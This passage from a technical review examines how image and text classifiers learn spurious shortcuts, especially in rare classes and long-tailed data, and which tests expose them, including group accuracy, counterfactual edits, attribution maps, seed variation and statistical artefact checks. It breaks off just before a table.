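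Most real datasets have both skews, so Nagarajan and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the statistical one. They made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. Together, the two copies formed a control dataset with neither skew. They then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the max-margin classifier stays the same, but the first gradient step changes. Networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than those trained on the control, both for digits with an added channel and for small photographs with a coloured line.

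### From minority groups to minority classes

These results concern minority groups, and Sagawa and colleagues' theory assumes two classes of equal size. A rare class limits how many exceptions to the shortcut there can be. If a share e of n positives lacks the cue, the class contains e × n exceptions, so for the same e, a smaller class leaves fewer exceptions for the model to fit in addition to the shortcut.

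CelebA's training set, for example, has 1,387 blond men. It would have about 7,900 if it had as many blond people as it has people with other hair colours, and the same share of them were men. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, the large networks labelled all 1,387 correctly during training but misclassified more than 60% of new blond men.

The shortcut here treats being a man as strong evidence against blond hair. This rule is wrong for only 2% of men, so it fits much better than "women are blond", which is wrong for 71,629 women in the training data. The shortcut is too narrow because it leaves out blond men, so only members of the minority class, people with blond hair, can contradict it.

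Counting exceptions also shows how the imbalance ratio can affect the choice. Suppose that 5% of tumour slides lack the tint and that 1% of all slides are too blurred for the cell rule. The table shows how many slides each rule would have to memorise:

| Training data | Tint rule | Cell rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tumour slides, 100 tumour-free slides, none of them tinted | 5 | 2 |
| 100 tumour slides, 3,000 tumour-free slides, none of them tinted | 5 | 31 |
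| 100 tumour slides, 3,000 tumour-free slides, 1% of them tinted | 35 | 31 |

Extra negatives without the tint increase the number of slides a classifier must memorise under the cell rule, but not under the tint rule. If even 1% of them have the tint, the cell rule again requires less memorisation. This count is rough because it gives every memorised slide equal weight and ignores rules that combine both features. In Hackstein and Bender's experiment with the planted hospital cue, 10% of the negatives had the cue, so extra negatives increased the memorisation the shortcut required. That fits the rise in accuracy at moderate ratios, though not the fall at 30 negatives per positive.

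If every positive has the cue and no negative does, as in the original tumour example, the classifier has no exceptions to memorise and the penalty for using the tint rule is a small constant.

### Patterns that appear in a handful of images

In Sagawa and colleagues' model, memorising one example has no effect on the others, because the noise values never recur. Details in real images can recur, and a network that memorises an image by such a detail will also respond to that detail in other images. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* cites a face classifier whose training data included a picture of Tony Blair with a pink background. The classifier gave "Tony Blair" a higher probability whenever a background was pink.

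The same paper tests how few images are enough by inserting a pattern into 1, 3, 5, 10 or more training images of one class, in three collections of 50,000 or 60,000 small images each. The patterns ranged from small marks to random noise covering the whole image. A network counted as responding to the pattern on a test image if adding the pattern raised the predicted probability of that class by more than ten percentage points.

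With the strongest noise pattern, the networks learned the association from one to three images for both classes tested in each of the three collections. They generally learned patterns covering the whole image more easily than small marks, which fits Hermann and colleagues' finding about size. A rise of ten points often leaves the classification unchanged, and accuracy on images with the pattern began to drop further only when about 10 to 100 training images contained it.

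Natural backgrounds can have the same effect. The researchers removed all photographs with one setting, such as autumn or water, from a training set of everyday photographs, then put back ten that showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, the network became significantly more likely to misclassify other objects in that setting as that kind of object. The ten photographs made up less than 0.02% of the training data, according to the paper.

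The inserted patterns appeared in no other class, so they had no counterexamples, like a watermark that happens to be on one or two positives and is too rare to appear among the negatives. The classes were not small, however. In the experiments with small images, each class had thousands of examples, and a network still learned a pattern that was useless for nearly all of them. In a class with ten examples, a pattern on three would cover a much larger share of the class, so training would probably depend on it more.

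In one result, networks with more parameters did not always learn the rare patterns more easily, which conflicts with the findings of Sagawa and colleagues. But the settings differ, because Sagawa and colleagues varied how well a network could memorise exceptions to a common shortcut, and a pattern with no exceptions requires no such memorising.

### When a stronger shortcut led to the true rule

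*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports an apparent exception to this. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied the share of the 16,384 training examples in which the shortcut gave the right answer.

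They trained 30 networks in each setting, with different random seeds. A run succeeded if, at any check during training, the network correctly labelled all 2,048 test lists on which the shortcut was wrong. "Heads" are the parts of a layer that select which numbers to combine:

| Network | Shortcut right in 50% | Shortcut right in 70% | Shortcut right in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
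| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Two-layer networks were more likely to succeed when the shortcut was more reliable. When the shortcut was 90% reliable, one-layer networks almost always kept relying on it through all 15,000 passes over the data, getting nearly every list that fitted it right and nearly every other list wrong.

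Chou and Hoang attribute the success to shortcut saturation. The network learns the shortcut first, and the examples that fit it soon have almost no error, so their gradients shrink. The network still misclassifies the exceptions, which keep producing large gradients. In a network with a second layer, these gradients can make the network learn the true rule alongside the shortcut and eventually replace the shortcut with it. The accuracy curves fit that account. In successful runs, accuracy on the exceptions first fell towards zero and then climbed to 100%, after anything from a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes.

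Large gradients from the exceptions are not enough, however. Training stalls when the gradients from the exceptions and from the examples that fit the shortcut cancel. If nine tenths of the examples fit the shortcut, the average gradient of the exceptions must then be nine times as large as that of the rest and point the opposite way. Chou and Hoang measured a similar ratio, 8.8, in the trapped networks with one layer and one head. Something about the second layer must let the network improve on the exceptions without getting worse on the rest. Chou and Hoang present their account as consistent with the evidence, but they did not test it by intervening in the networks.

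The two labels were equally common in these experiments, so "imbalance" refers to the groups, not the classes. A shortcut that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question carries no information, so the networks trained at 50% had no useful shortcut to learn. Their failure shows only that they could not learn the true rule from those examples in that time. On an easier version with numbers from 0 to 10, balanced data did not prevent learning, and the networks with two layers and two heads succeeded in all ten runs at 50%.

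A plausible alternative to saturation is that learning the shortcut involves learning part of the true rule. A network has to distinguish odd numbers from even ones both to tell whether a sum is odd and to tell whether the largest number is odd. Chou and Hoang measured how clearly the attention heads made this distinction, using a score that cannot exceed 0.87. Networks with two layers and two heads scored 0.80 at 90%, when they ranked the numbers by size most strongly. At 50%, they scored 0.29.

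A further experiment supports this reading. The label was the remainder of the sum after division by three, and the shortcut was the remainder of the first number. When the shortcut was right a third of the time, which is chance, the networks with two layers and two heads never succeeded. They succeeded in 93% of runs when it was right in 15% of examples, and in 90% when it was right in 50%. At 15%, a rule that used only the first number could be right about 43% of the time at best, so it could hardly saturate, but training would still favor computing remainders.

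If this explanation is correct, the tumour detector would not get the same benefit, because learning to measure the tint does not help a network recognise cancer cells. The benefit of a second layer is also uncertain. In a fourth task, which used the remainder of the largest number, the best one-layer setting succeeded in 50% of runs and the best two-layer setting in 27%. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 networks with two layers and two heads reached the true rule at 90%, but 15 of those 21 later lost it.

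The biggest difference from a rare class is probably the number of exceptions. At 90%, the training data contained about 1,640 lists that contradicted the shortcut. If a class has 100 positives and 5% of them lack the cue, there are only five exceptions, and a network can memorise those long before their gradients make it learn another rule.

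## Measured reliance on shortcuts in rare classes

A classifier can do badly on a rare class without using a shortcut. It may have overfitted to details in the few training images that do not recur in new ones. It may also need too much evidence before it chooses the class, because the class was rare in training. In that case, a different threshold would fix much of the problem. A more specific sign of reliance on a shortcut is that the classifier's answer depends on something irrelevant, such as the background.

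Researchers test whether this dependence is stronger in rare classes by comparing them with common classes within one network. They usually train the network on a long-tailed dataset, which has a few large classes and many small ones. The imbalance ratio of such a dataset is the size of its largest class divided by the size of its smallest, not the number of negatives per positive.

### Image regions that support a prediction

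Wan and colleagues observed that images of a rare class often share a setting. They looked for the effect in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 classes and 500 training images per class. They trained one network on the full set and another on a long-tailed version. The highest imbalance ratio they used for this set was 100, which leaves 500 images in the largest class and five in the smallest.

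For each image, they computed a class activation map from both networks. This map shows how much each part of the image contributes to the score for a class. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of feature maps, which are grids that record where each feature appears. Let A_k(u) be the value of the k-th feature map at location u, and w_k the weight that the final layer gives this feature for the class in question. The class activation map is

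M(u) = max(0, Σ_k w_k A_k(u))

The map is bright over the water if the ocean behind a speedboat activates features with large weights for "speedboat". The paper's illustration shows roughly this for speedboats, a rare class, whereas for the tench, a common class, the map is bright over the fish.

Wan and colleagues divided each map by its total, so that it gives each location's share of the evidence, and then compared the maps from the two networks by their cosine similarity:

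Σ_u M₁(u) M₂(u) / (‖M₁‖ × ‖M₂‖)

The result is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap. Suppose an image has four parts, and the balanced network's map puts 70% of the evidence on the part with the object and 10% on each of the others. A map that puts 70% on a different part has a similarity of 0.31 to the balanced network's map, and a map that spreads the evidence evenly has a similarity of 0.69.

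For common classes, the long-tailed network's maps closely matched those of the balanced network. For rare classes, the similarity dropped substantially.

Adding a constant to a class's score leaves its map unchanged, so a shifted threshold does not explain the drop. Overfitting is harder to exclude, because weights that fit accidental details of a class's five images will also make the map bright in odd places, even if those places do not show a background the images share. Wan and colleagues planted no cues in the images, so any cue arose naturally, but the similarity score does not identify it.

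The score also depends on the balanced network being a fair reference. Wan and colleagues expect 500 varied images per class to make settings and textures less reliable cues, but they acknowledge that the balanced network's maps are not a ground truth. If nearly every speedboat in the full collection is on water, the balanced network can use the water too. A long-tailed network with the same shortcut would then get a high similarity.

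They also say that low similarity could come from confusion between similar classes, random variation between training runs or coarse maps. Confusion is probably common in rare classes. At an imbalance ratio of 100, four methods designed for long-tailed data correctly classified only 25% to 35% of test images from classes with fewer than 20 training images. The map for the correct class therefore often describes a class that the network did not choose.

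The two networks also differ in how much data they were trained on. The full collection has 50,000 training images, while the long-tailed version at a ratio of 100 has fewer than 11,000. A network trained on a small but equal number of images per class would separate the effect of scarcity from that of imbalance. Comparing two balanced networks trained with different random seeds would show how much the maps vary from the seed alone.

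For each image from a rare class, Wan and colleagues also computed the map for the common class that the long-tailed network rated most probable. This map resembled the balanced network's map for the correct class more closely than the long-tailed network's map for the rare class did. The long-tailed network's two maps use the same features and differ only in the final layer's weights, so the network seems to detect the object even though its weights for the rare class draw on other features. The comparison somewhat favours the common class, because Wan and colleagues chose that class for its high score on the image, and a high score requires strong features somewhere, probably on the object.

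A more direct check uses photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012 with outlined objects. A network fine-tuned on a long-tailed subset put 0.85 times as much evidence inside the outlines as outside them, so slightly more than half fell on the background. Wan and colleagues' remedy, which trains the network to make its maps for rare classes resemble those for common ones, raised the ratio to 1.56. Both ratios are averages over all classes, so they do not show whether the background mattered more in the rare ones.

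### Invariance learned on common classes

A classifier is invariant to a change in the input if the change does not affect its output. Lighting varies in much the same way for every kind of object, so a network that has learned to be invariant to lighting in common classes could in principle be invariant to it in rare classes too. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this happens.

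They built long-tailed training sets from Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. Each set had 7,864 images, with 4,828 in the largest class and five in the smallest. In one version, they rotated every image by a random angle. In another, they gave every image a random background shade, and in a third, they randomly thickened or thinned the strokes. They repeated this with 30 random orderings of the classes, so that the same characters were not always the rare ones.

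To measure invariance, they applied further random changes of the same kind to test images and compared the network's predicted probabilities before and after. If P(j | x) is the probability of class j for the original image and P(j | x′) is the probability for the changed one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions is

Σ_j P(j | x) × ln[P(j | x) / P(j | x′)]

This is zero if the change has no effect. With two classes, it is 0.23 if the probability of the first class falls from 90% to 60%, and 1.76 if it falls to 10%.

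The average divergence increased as class size decreased, for all three kinds of change and for two types of network. Sampling the classes equally often in the last part of training generally made the networks more invariant, but their invariance still depended strongly on class size. Equal sampling repeats the few images of a rare class without adding new angles or shades.

The smaller classes had fewer characters as well as fewer angles and shades, so Zhou and colleagues ran a control to separate the two effects. They gave every class five original characters and enlarged some classes only by adding more randomly altered copies of those five. The trend was the same, which suggests that a lack of variation is the main cause.

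If a class has five images at random angles, the largest gap between neighbouring angles averages about 164 degrees, so the class has no examples over almost half of the circle. With 100 images, the largest gap averages about 19 degrees. The network is trained on characters at every angle in the common classes, but what it learns from them does not fully transfer to the rare classes.

The same could happen with the tumour slides. Even if the 3,000 tumour-free slides came from many hospitals and showed every shade of stain, a network might not learn that the shade is irrelevant in slides with a tumour.

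This experiment measures a weakness that makes shortcuts possible, not whether networks use them. Zhou and colleagues applied the changes at random in every class, so any match between angle and label was due to chance. A network may fail on an unfamiliar angle without treating the angle as evidence for any class, and ordinary overfitting would cause the same failure. A shifted decision threshold is a less likely explanation, because the trend persisted when classes were sampled equally, and a constant preference for common classes affects both versions of an image.

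The weakness also does not always reduce accuracy much. Zhou and colleagues trained further networks with an unlimited supply of the true random changes. Average accuracy over the classes rose from 39% to 54% with varied strokes, but only from 42% to 44% with varied backgrounds. Most of the errors with varied backgrounds must therefore have had other causes.

The experiments on natural variation measured accuracy but not invariance. On a long-tailed set of German traffic signs, photographed in varied light and weather, adding artificially varied images of the rare signs raised average accuracy from 64% to 75%. This gain is consistent with poor invariance in the rare classes, but the added images could also have reduced overfitting in general. The same method brought no improvement on iNaturalist, which has photographs of 8,142 species.

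### Uneven attributes inside classes

Even in a class with plenty of images, some backgrounds, colours and poses are much rarer than others. *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) calls these properties attributes and introduces two benchmarks in which both classes and attributes are unevenly distributed. The attributes occur naturally in ordinary photographs.

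The first benchmark, ImageNet-GLT, has about 113,000 training images in 1,000 classes, with 570 in the largest class and four in the smallest. ImageNet has no attribute labels, so Tang and colleagues used a pretrained network to sort the images of each class into six clusters of similar appearance. Two test sets have equal numbers of images per class. One has the natural mix of attributes, and the other has ten images from each cluster, which gives rare attributes much more weight.

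The following accuracies are for a network trained in the ordinary way:

| Training images in the class | Natural mix of attributes | Even mix of attributes | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 59.3% | 51.0% | 14% |
| 20 to 100 | 37.0% | 28.5% | 23% |
| Fewer than 20 | 14.4% | 10.3% | 29% |

The rarest classes lose the largest share of their accuracy when the attributes change. They started with so little accuracy, however, that this loss is only four percentage points, compared with more than eight for the other classes.

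Some of this pattern comes from the threshold. With logit adjustment, which corrects each class's score for how common the class was in training, the three relative losses become 16%, 21% and 24%, and the absolute loss is between 7 and 9 percentage points in every row. The relative loss still grows as classes get smaller, but less steeply.

These numbers are not enough to establish that the network relied on shortcuts, because the clusters group images by overall appearance. A cluster may correspond to a background, but it may also correspond to a viewpoint or a subtype of the object, which is hardly a spurious feature. A class with four training images covers at most four of the six clusters. Lower accuracy on the missing clusters could mean that the network relied on a shortcut, or only that it had never seen such objects.

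### Methods that rebalance only the classes

Tang and colleagues report both accuracy and precision to distinguish better features from a shifted threshold. Accuracy is the share of a class's images that the network identifies correctly, and precision is the share of images assigned to the class that belong there. Shifting the threshold to favor a class raises its accuracy but usually lowers its precision, while better features can raise both.

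The next table gives results on the test set with even attributes. Classifier retraining keeps the learned features and retrains only the final layer, sampling the classes equally. Invariant feature learning, Tang and colleagues' own method, repeatedly draws a second training sample with more of the images that are difficult for the network, and pulls the features of each class together across both samples.

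| Method | Accuracy, rare classes | Precision, rare classes | Accuracy, all classes | Precision, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.3% | 49.1% | 34.8% | 40.7% |
| Classifier retraining | 19.9% | 33.5% | 37.6% | 37.5% |
| Logit adjustment | 24.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 37.6% |
| Invariant feature learning | 13.6% | 51.4% | 38.0% | 44.5% |

Logit adjustment more than doubled the share of rare-class images that the network identified, but fewer than a third of its rare-class predictions were correct. With invariant feature learning, the network identified far fewer rare-class images, and its rare-class predictions were correct more often. The better choice depends on how harmful a missed case is, though only invariant feature learning shows signs of better features.

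*Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about logit adjustment in a different way. In its experiment, fine-tuning a pretrained network with an ordinary loss and applying logit adjustment only to the final classifier worked about as well as applying the adjustment to the whole network. This suggests that logit adjustment mainly balances the classifier and does little for the features of rare classes.

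Some methods that use only class sizes improved both overall accuracy and precision. BBN, which combines a branch trained on the original data with one that samples rare classes more often, raised accuracy on the same test from 34.8% to 37.9% and precision from 40.7% to 41.8%. LDAM, which enforces a wider margin for rarer classes, also improved both on the second benchmark, although precision rose only very slightly. Rebalancing classes therefore sometimes does more than move a threshold.

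Tang and colleagues also trained networks on 114 images of every class, so that only the attributes were unevenly distributed. With ordinary training, accuracy was 57% on images from the two most common clusters of each class and 28% on images from the two rarest. Most methods for rebalancing classes changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, as expected, because the dataset had no class imbalance to correct. These results confirm that equal class sizes do not remove the difference in accuracy between common and rare attributes.

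Their error analysis describes a mechanism missing from the tumour example. Tractors are common in the training data and usually stand in fields. When a rarer harvester stands in a field, the network may label it a tractor. A shortcut for the common class can therefore cause errors on the rare class, even if the network's rule for the rare class is sound. In a map comparison like Wan and colleagues', such an image could have a normal map for "harvester" and still get the wrong label.

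Results on the second benchmark, MSCOCO-GLT, show that balancing the classes can do more harm than good. The benchmark has 29 classes of everyday objects, and the "person" class makes up over 40% of the uneven training set. Cutting all classes to the same size shrank the set from 144,000 images to 32,000, and accuracy on the corresponding tests with more evenly distributed attributes fell from 64% to 50%.

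### A later method on the same benchmarks

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) obtained higher scores on both benchmarks in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation*. During training, a small second network adjusts the class scores of each image. They train this second network on a separate set of edited images. An image keeps its label if they replace the background, but its label becomes "not this class" if they remove the object and leave the background.

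They also tested the method without the edited images, which helps to show how much the backgrounds matter. The accuracies on ImageNet-GLT are:

| Method | Natural mix of attributes | Even mix of attributes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.5% | 34.8% | 7.8 |
| Invariant feature learning | 46.0% | 38.0% | 8.0 |
| Score adjustment, no edited backgrounds | 50.9% | 41.6% | 9.3 |
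| Score adjustment with edited backgrounds | 52.0% | 43.0% | 9.0 |

Precision rose along with accuracy, so a shifted threshold doesn't explain all of the improvement. But most of the improvement came without the edited backgrounds, which added only 1.5 percentage points on the test with even attributes and 1.1 on the other. If background shortcuts caused most of the errors, the edits would probably have had a larger effect, unless they did not remove those shortcuts.

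None of the methods narrowed the gap between the two tests. In every row, the network loses 17% or 18% of its accuracy when the attributes are evenly distributed. The newer methods recognise more images of all kinds, but by this measure they depend on common attributes about as much as ordinary training does.

The comparison with older methods is also uneven because this method uses extra information from the separate set, which is balanced across classes and attribute clusters. The set has ten images for each of the six clusters in every class, or 60 per class, while the rarest class has only four images in the training set. The extra images affect the classifier only through the score adjustments, but they could still provide considerable information about which rules generalise. The published results for these benchmarks average over all classes, so they do not show whether the rare classes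 gained most.

### Two-class problems in medicine and text

Most medical classifiers distinguish between two classes, which makes it harder to attribute a shortcut to just one class. In a network with 100 classes, each class has its own weights and map, but a tumour detector has a single boundary, so any feature that makes "tumour" more likely makes "no tumour" less likely by the same amount.

*Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis* (Zuo, Mak and colleagues, 2025) defines class-feature bias as reliance on features that are informative about only some of the classes. Its example is body mass index, which is often high in people with diabetes but also high in many people without it. The formal definition requires a feature to change the probability of one class and leave the probability of another unchanged. This is impossible with only two classes, because their probabilities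 must add up to 1.

The idea still makes sense if it refers to errors. A classifier that relies on body mass index may find most people with diabetes and raise many false alarms among the others. Zuo and colleagues therefore compare the average loss on positives with the average loss on negatives, and add a penalty for the difference:

|L_pos − L_neg|

They tested this on five small datasets, including interviews with 189 people for diagnosing depression, speech recordings for diagnosing dementia, and 780 breast ultrasound images. They report that the penalty improved generalisation and that class-feature bias can harm performance.

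However, a difference between the two losses is weak evidence of a shortcut. Zuo and colleagues explain that class imbalance can also cause this difference by leaving the minority class with the higher loss. Overfitting can cause it too. Equal losses do not rule out a shortcut either, since the tint rule would have a low loss on both classes. Some of their datasets are also balanced. The dementia recordings, for example, come from 78 patients and 78 healthy people, so an improvement there is not evidence about rare classes.

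Changing the cue separately in each class is more informative. The hospital cue that Hackstein and Bender planted in Camelyon17 would allow this, but they averaged accuracy over both classes. Winkler and colleagues' photographs of moles and melanomas do allow it. Their classifier found nearly all the melanomas even without ink, so it did not need the ink to recognise them. The ink instead caused false alarms on harmless moles, the negative class.

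The text classifiers that Dixon and colleagues studied erred in the same direction. Their shortcut for detecting toxic comments, the rare class, was also too broad, so they flagged harmless sentences as toxic.

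## Why held-out accuracy misses the problem and which tests find it

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can score well on held-out data because those data share the collection bias of the training data. If 95% of tumour slides have the reddish tint and no tumour-free slides do, a detector that responds only to the tint will have a recall (the share of positives it finds) of about 95%, and a good detector of cancer cells might score no higher.

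The test set also contains few positives, so it measures recall imprecisely. If a detector finds 18 of 20 tumours, its observed recall p̂ is 90%. With t test positives and z = 1.96, a standard 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval) is

[p̂ + z²/(2t) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/t + z²/(4t²))] / (1 + z²/t)

If a classifier's measured recall is 90%, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from 70% to 97% when the test set has 20 positives, from 83% to 94% with 100, and from 88% to 92% with 1,000. Adding negatives does not narrow the interval, because recall depends only on the positives.

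Positives that could expose the shortcut are even rarer. If 5% of tumours lack the tint, a test set with 20 tumours contains one untinted tumour on average. If the detector misses it, the interval for recall on untinted tumours runs from 0% to 79%. Even if the detector misses all five untinted tumours in a test set with 100 tumours, the interval extends to 43%.

Small test sets also make it hard to choose between classifiers. A detector with a true recall of 75% has a 9% chance of finding at least 18 of 20 tumours. If developers compare ten such detectors whose errors are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one will find that many. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reports that its validation sets, the held-out data for choosing models and settings, had too few minority-group examples for these choices to be reliable.

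Held-out data does, by contrast, expose reliance on a chance correlation, because the accidental match does not recur there. The sum of 100 noise features described earlier would typically find only one or two of 20 held-out positives, a clear failure. Partial reliance on chance features is harder to notice. If it lowers a detector's recall from 95% to 75%, the expected number of positives found falls only from 19 to 15, and a single test could easily give the same count at either recall.

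### Splitting by source and scoring by group

Developers can detect collection bias by holding out whole sources instead of random examples. For example, they can train on slides from some hospitals and test on slides from others. Medical researchers call a test on data from elsewhere external validation, and *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) points out that reporting guidelines for medical studies have long included it.

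Testing on a held-out hospital requires positives from at least two sources. In the original tumour example, all the positives come from one cancer centre, so either the training set or the test set would have none. With only a few hospitals, the result also depends heavily on which one is held out. A split by hospital misses any cue that the old and new hospitals share. A drop in accuracy is not proof of a shortcut either, since the new hospital may have harder cases.

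Worst-group accuracy can reveal a shortcut without test data from a new source, but someone must label the spurious feature in every test example. It can be much lower than average accuracy. In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) trained a network in the ordinary way to tell whether chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset showed an abnormality. They then split each class into groups by race and gender. The network's accuracy was 90.8% on average but 22.0% in the worst group.

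When one class is rare, a figure like that may reflect only a badly placed threshold. Comparing groups within the class, such as tumours with and without the tint, is more informative because a badly placed threshold lowers recall in both groups, while reliance on the tint lowers recall mainly for tumours without it. This comparison again requires some untinted tumours.

### Altered copies of an input

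Developers can test a suspected cue without finding natural counterexamples by changing the cue and leaving the rest of the input alone, as Winkler and colleagues did when they drew ink around moles. Each example serves as its own control, so the test works with few positives. Suppose removing the tint from 20 tumour slides changes six answers from "tumour" to "no tumour" and none the other way. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of a result this one-sided would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%.

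Making the change in both directions is useful. Removing the tint from tumour slides shows whether the detector misses tumours without it, and adding it to tumour-free slides shows whether the tint causes false alarms.

The developers must already suspect the cue and be able to change it without changing anything else. Software that recolours a slide may also blur the cells, and the detector may be reacting to the blur. A control edit, such as recolouring the slide to another shade of red, helps to separate the effect of the tint from that of the blur. The test can also miss a cue when a second cue always occurs with it. If the tint always appears with a scanner artefact, removing only the tint may not change the prediction, because the artefact is enough for the detector to predict "tumour".

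### Attribution maps

The class activation maps used to study rare classes are one kind of attribution map. Attribution maps can reveal a cue nobody suspected, but only if the viewer recognises that the highlighted region is irrelevant.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score for a class and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides a neuron's share of the score among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions, until the whole score is distributed over the pixels. In one example, a network learned to recognise smiles from photographs whose corner watermark was usually bolder when the person was smiling. The resulting maps of pixel scores clearly highlighted the watermark.

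These maps would be much less useful for detecting reliance on the reddish tint. The tint covers the whole slide, including the cancer cells, so a map that is bright over those cells doesn't show whether the classifier is using the tint or the cells. According to the study, colour casts and background textures are hard to assess this way because they overlap with other features.

A few maps that show no shortcut are also weak evidence, since many images may not contain the cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues addressed this in their study of horse pictures by sorting large numbers of maps into clusters. The reproducibility study used the same technique to find the minority groups automatically, but the technique worked poorly when the features were complex or the groups very small. This is a serious limitation for a rare class, where the counterexamples may be too few to form a cluster.

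Achara and Manickam (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, also sort maps into recurring patterns, using five image collections that include Camelyon17. The groups had different error rates, so a reviewer can start with the group with the highest. The method requires maps that already separate evidence for the task from evidence for a suspected attribute, so a reviewer still has to suspect an attribute first.

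### Classifiers that differ only in random seed

The random seed of a training run determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Classifiers that have the same accuracy on held-out data can still behave differently under new conditions, so developers can train several with different seeds and compare them under those conditions.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten classifiers, differing only in their random seeds, to detect diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) in photographs of the back of the eye. The classifiers' AUC scores varied little on the ordinary test but more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 for the comparison, but the difference in variability was still statistically significant (z = 2.47, p = 0.007).

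In a similar experiment on photographs of skin conditions, overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but accuracy on individual skin types varied. The skin types were rough estimates by non-dermatologists, so some patients were probably in the wrong group.

The effect was larger in ordinary photographs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet:

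| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 percentage points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 percentage points |

A classifier that did well on one kind of corrupted image did not necessarily do well on another, so a single stress test is not enough to choose the best seed.

Another of their experiments used health records to predict acute kidney injury, which was present in only 2.27% of the examples. The seed affected how much a classifier relied on the patient's physiology and how much on traces of hospital routine.

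This approach requires several training runs and a relevant stress test, such as images from a new hospital or altered copies. Agreement between seeds does not rule out a shortcut, because training may produce the same one with every seed, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments with simple features.

### Forcing classifiers to use different features

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, deal with this problem by training many classifiers together and penalising them for being alike. For each classifier, they compute the input gradient, which shows how its score would respond to a small change in each part of the input. For two classifiers with gradients g₁ and g₂, the penalty is

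cos²(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂)² / (‖g₁‖² ‖g₂‖²)

This is 1 if both classifiers respond to the same changes and 0 if their gradients are perpendicular. Used alone, the penalty mostly produced classifiers that each relied on one or a few pixels. Adding another penalty, which discouraged sensitivity to changes that do not occur in natural images, fixed this.

One test of the method used collages of four small pictures, showing a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one of the four was enough to determine the label. Ordinary training produced a classifier that used only the handwritten digit. It was about 99% accurate when the digit indicated the label and about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, when only one of the other pictures did. When eight classifiers were trained together and then fine-tuned, the best one for each picture reached 99.7%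 for the digit, 90.9% for the house number, 81.4% for the clothing and 67.4% for the vehicle. Each figure is close to what a classifier trained for that picture alone could achieve.

Teney and colleagues then used Camelyon17 to test whether many solutions also exist for real tumour images. They kept a trained network's features fixed and retrained only the final weighted sum. Changing the seed had almost no effect, and accuracy at the test hospital stayed at about 68.4%. When they trained 12 classifiers with both constraints, the best in each run averaged 81.6% at the test hospital. Accuracy at the training hospitals did not correlate with accuracy at the test hospital, so an ordinary held-out test could not have identified the best classifier.

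The method shows how far a solution is from being unique, but someone still has to choose the right one. Teney and colleagues picked the best classifiers using labelled images from the new hospital, and found that just under 1,000 would have been enough. If only 1% of those images were positive, the choice would depend on about ten tumours.

### Testing the data for single-feature artefacts

The tests so far examine a trained classifier. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, instead look for suspicious features in the training data, mainly in text. They start from the assumption that in a language task no single word should carry information about the label. If a word occurs m times, the share of those occurrences with a given label, p̂, should then be close to the label's overall share, p₀. They measure the deviation by

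z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/m)

They applied this to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three labels and a vocabulary of 28,000 words. Testing so many words at the usual thresholds would produce hundreds of false alarms, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm, here 1%, by the number of tests. A word then needs a z of about 5 to count as an artefact.

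Many words passed, including common ones only slightly associated with one label. The words most clearly associated with the label "neutral", for instance, were "for" and "to". To find out whether classifiers use such words, Gardner and colleagues gave a trained network single words as inputs. The network gave the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with high z-values than for words with low ones. They acknowledge that these inputs are unnatural and may not show how the network treats the words in a sentence.

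The test also shows why biased collection becomes easier to detect as a dataset grows. Suppose that there are two equally common labels and that the people collecting the data discard a share r of the examples in which a word appears with the "wrong" label. Of every two examples with the word, one has the right label and is kept, while only 1 − r of the other remains. The share with the right label is therefore

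1 / (2 − r)

If r is 10%, the expected p̂ stays at 52.6% as the dataset grows. But the standard error shrinks as the word appears more often, so the expected z rises from about 0.5 with 100 occurrences to 5.3 with 10,000. If the correlation is due to chance, p̂ instead moves towards p₀ as the dataset grows.

A rare class may never have enough examples for this. The same approach can test whether a feature is more common among positives than among negatives. Suppose that half of the negatives have the feature and that there are 20 positives. The table gives the probability of detecting the association when the overall risk of a false alarm is 1%:

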